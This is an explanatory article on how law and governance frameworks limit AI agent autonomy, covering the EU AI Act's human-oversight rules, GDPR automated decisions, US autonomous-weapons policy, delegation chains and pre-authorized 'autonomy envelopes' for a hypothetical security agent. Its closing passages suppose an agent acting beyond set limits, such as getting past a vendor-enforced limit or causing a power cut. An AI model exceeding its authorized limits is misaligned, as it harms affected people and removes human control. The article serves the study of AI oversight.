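Legal rules restrict how much autonomy a company can give an AI agent, but they rarely specify a level. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

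As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A system that acts first and informs a person afterwards, level 7 of the ten levels of automation, could comply if that person can monitor and stop it, but a level 10 system, which gives people no role, could not. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

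Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't define effective oversight. It doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee or set how many errors they must catch. It also makes the provider, the company that supplies the system, responsible for making users aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A warning in the manual won't help an analyst who has 300 requests to approve. Article 26 does require companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court could interpret "support" as including enough time.

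Companies don't have to comply yet because the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements. The new dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only protects an ordinary company's servers probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't restrict its autonomy.

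### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically dismissing a server's administrator would fall under this rule, but isolating the server normally would not.

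There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A bank could therefore let software refuse a loan in some circumstances, but the applicant could ask for an employee to review the case.

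The word "solely" leaves the most room for argument. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision can still be solely automated even if a manager clicks "approve". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must meaningfully oversee it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

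At level 5, a person approves the computer's suggestion. For decisions covered by Article 22, this is lawful only if the person really considers the case. Level 6 is riskier because the computer's decision takes effect unless someone objects in time, and a dismissal made this way looks like a solely automated decision. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so the rule may change.

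### Human judgment over the use of force

The January 2023 revision of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, though senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Some defenses against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are exempt from that review.

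The word "appropriate" lets the department require less human involvement for a system that intercepts missiles than for one that attacks people. It also makes it hard for outsiders to show that the department has broken the rule. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover the security agent even if the Army used the agent.

The 2023 wording may change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June required the department to update its policy as part of adopting AI faster. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), published in July, describes continuing disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

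Military planners already expect people to have a smaller role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future.

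### Passing on authority and responsibility together

The analyst with 300 requests has responsibility without enough control. The opposite problem arises when an agent has authority but nobody is accountable for how the agent uses it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework meant to prevent both. Under this framework, delegating a task should also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits.

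This becomes difficult when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the security agent hires a forensic agent from another company, which then hires a third agent to read the logs. Under the framework, each agent passes on only the permissions the next one needs, so the third agent can read the logs of one server but not change them. Each agent remains accountable for the work it delegates. If the third agent misreads the logs and the security agent's company loses money, that company claims against the forensic firm, which can claim against its own supplier.

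In a long chain of delegation, nobody could expect the analyst to check every supplier. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks. They also propose a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

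An AI agent can't be liable, so a company has to take legal responsibility for what the agent promises. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the party taking on a task deposit money in advance and forfeit the money if it fails. But if the forensic firm deposits $10,000 and its mistake causes a $600,000 outage, the deposit covers less than 2% of the loss. A larger deposit or insurance would raise the price, and the researchers worry that safety could become a luxury. They ran no experiments, so it remains unclear whether vendors would accept such terms.

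### When nobody can authorize the action

Transferring authority is even harder when the agent has to act before anyone can respond. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) calls this the "governance latency gap". In its example, a defense system for an electricity grid detects malicious commands and isolates part of a substation's network within milliseconds. If the isolation contributes to a power cut, investigators may find that nobody made the decision at that moment.

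Yazdinejad and colleagues conclude that people must exercise their authority beforehand, through the system's design. They propose setting pre-authorized limits like those described earlier, which they call an "autonomy envelope", and thresholds at which the system must involve a person. The table applies their proposal to the security agent.

| Part of the proposal | Possible rule for the security agent |
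|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Isolate ordinary servers; restrict traffic on critical ones |
| Forbidden actions | Isolate a critical server; delete anything |
| Time limit | End each restriction after 30 minutes unless a person renews it |
| Safe fallback | If the logs become unavailable, take no new action and call the analyst |
| Thresholds for involving a person | Low confidence, high risk, a long-running response or effects on another company's network |

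Crossing any one threshold requires the system to ask for authorization or continue with reduced powers. Independent investigators should also be able to reconstruct each decision from protected logs that record the evidence, the assessment and the version of the rules in force.

Effects on other networks are a particular concern because power grids cross borders. If one country's system blocks traffic and disrupts its neighbor's grid, the neighbor may mistake the disruption for an attack. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend that operators agree in advance on acceptable automatic responses and notify each other when one occurs.

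The substation case is hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that defense systems with this much discretion are still largely conceptual. Existing defense systems mostly follow predefined rules under human oversight. The paper also divides accountability among designers, vendors, operators and owners without settling who should pay if a customer is injured, so the four companies could each blame the others.

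Before an incident, a company can partly settle who will be accountable for it. It could require a named executive to sign the agent's limits and answer for any harm the agent does within them. Its contract with the vendor could make the vendor liable if the agent gets past a limit the vendor's software was supposed to enforce. Neither arrangement would prevent an injured customer from suing the company, but an analyst who was asleep when the agent acted would not have to take the blame.
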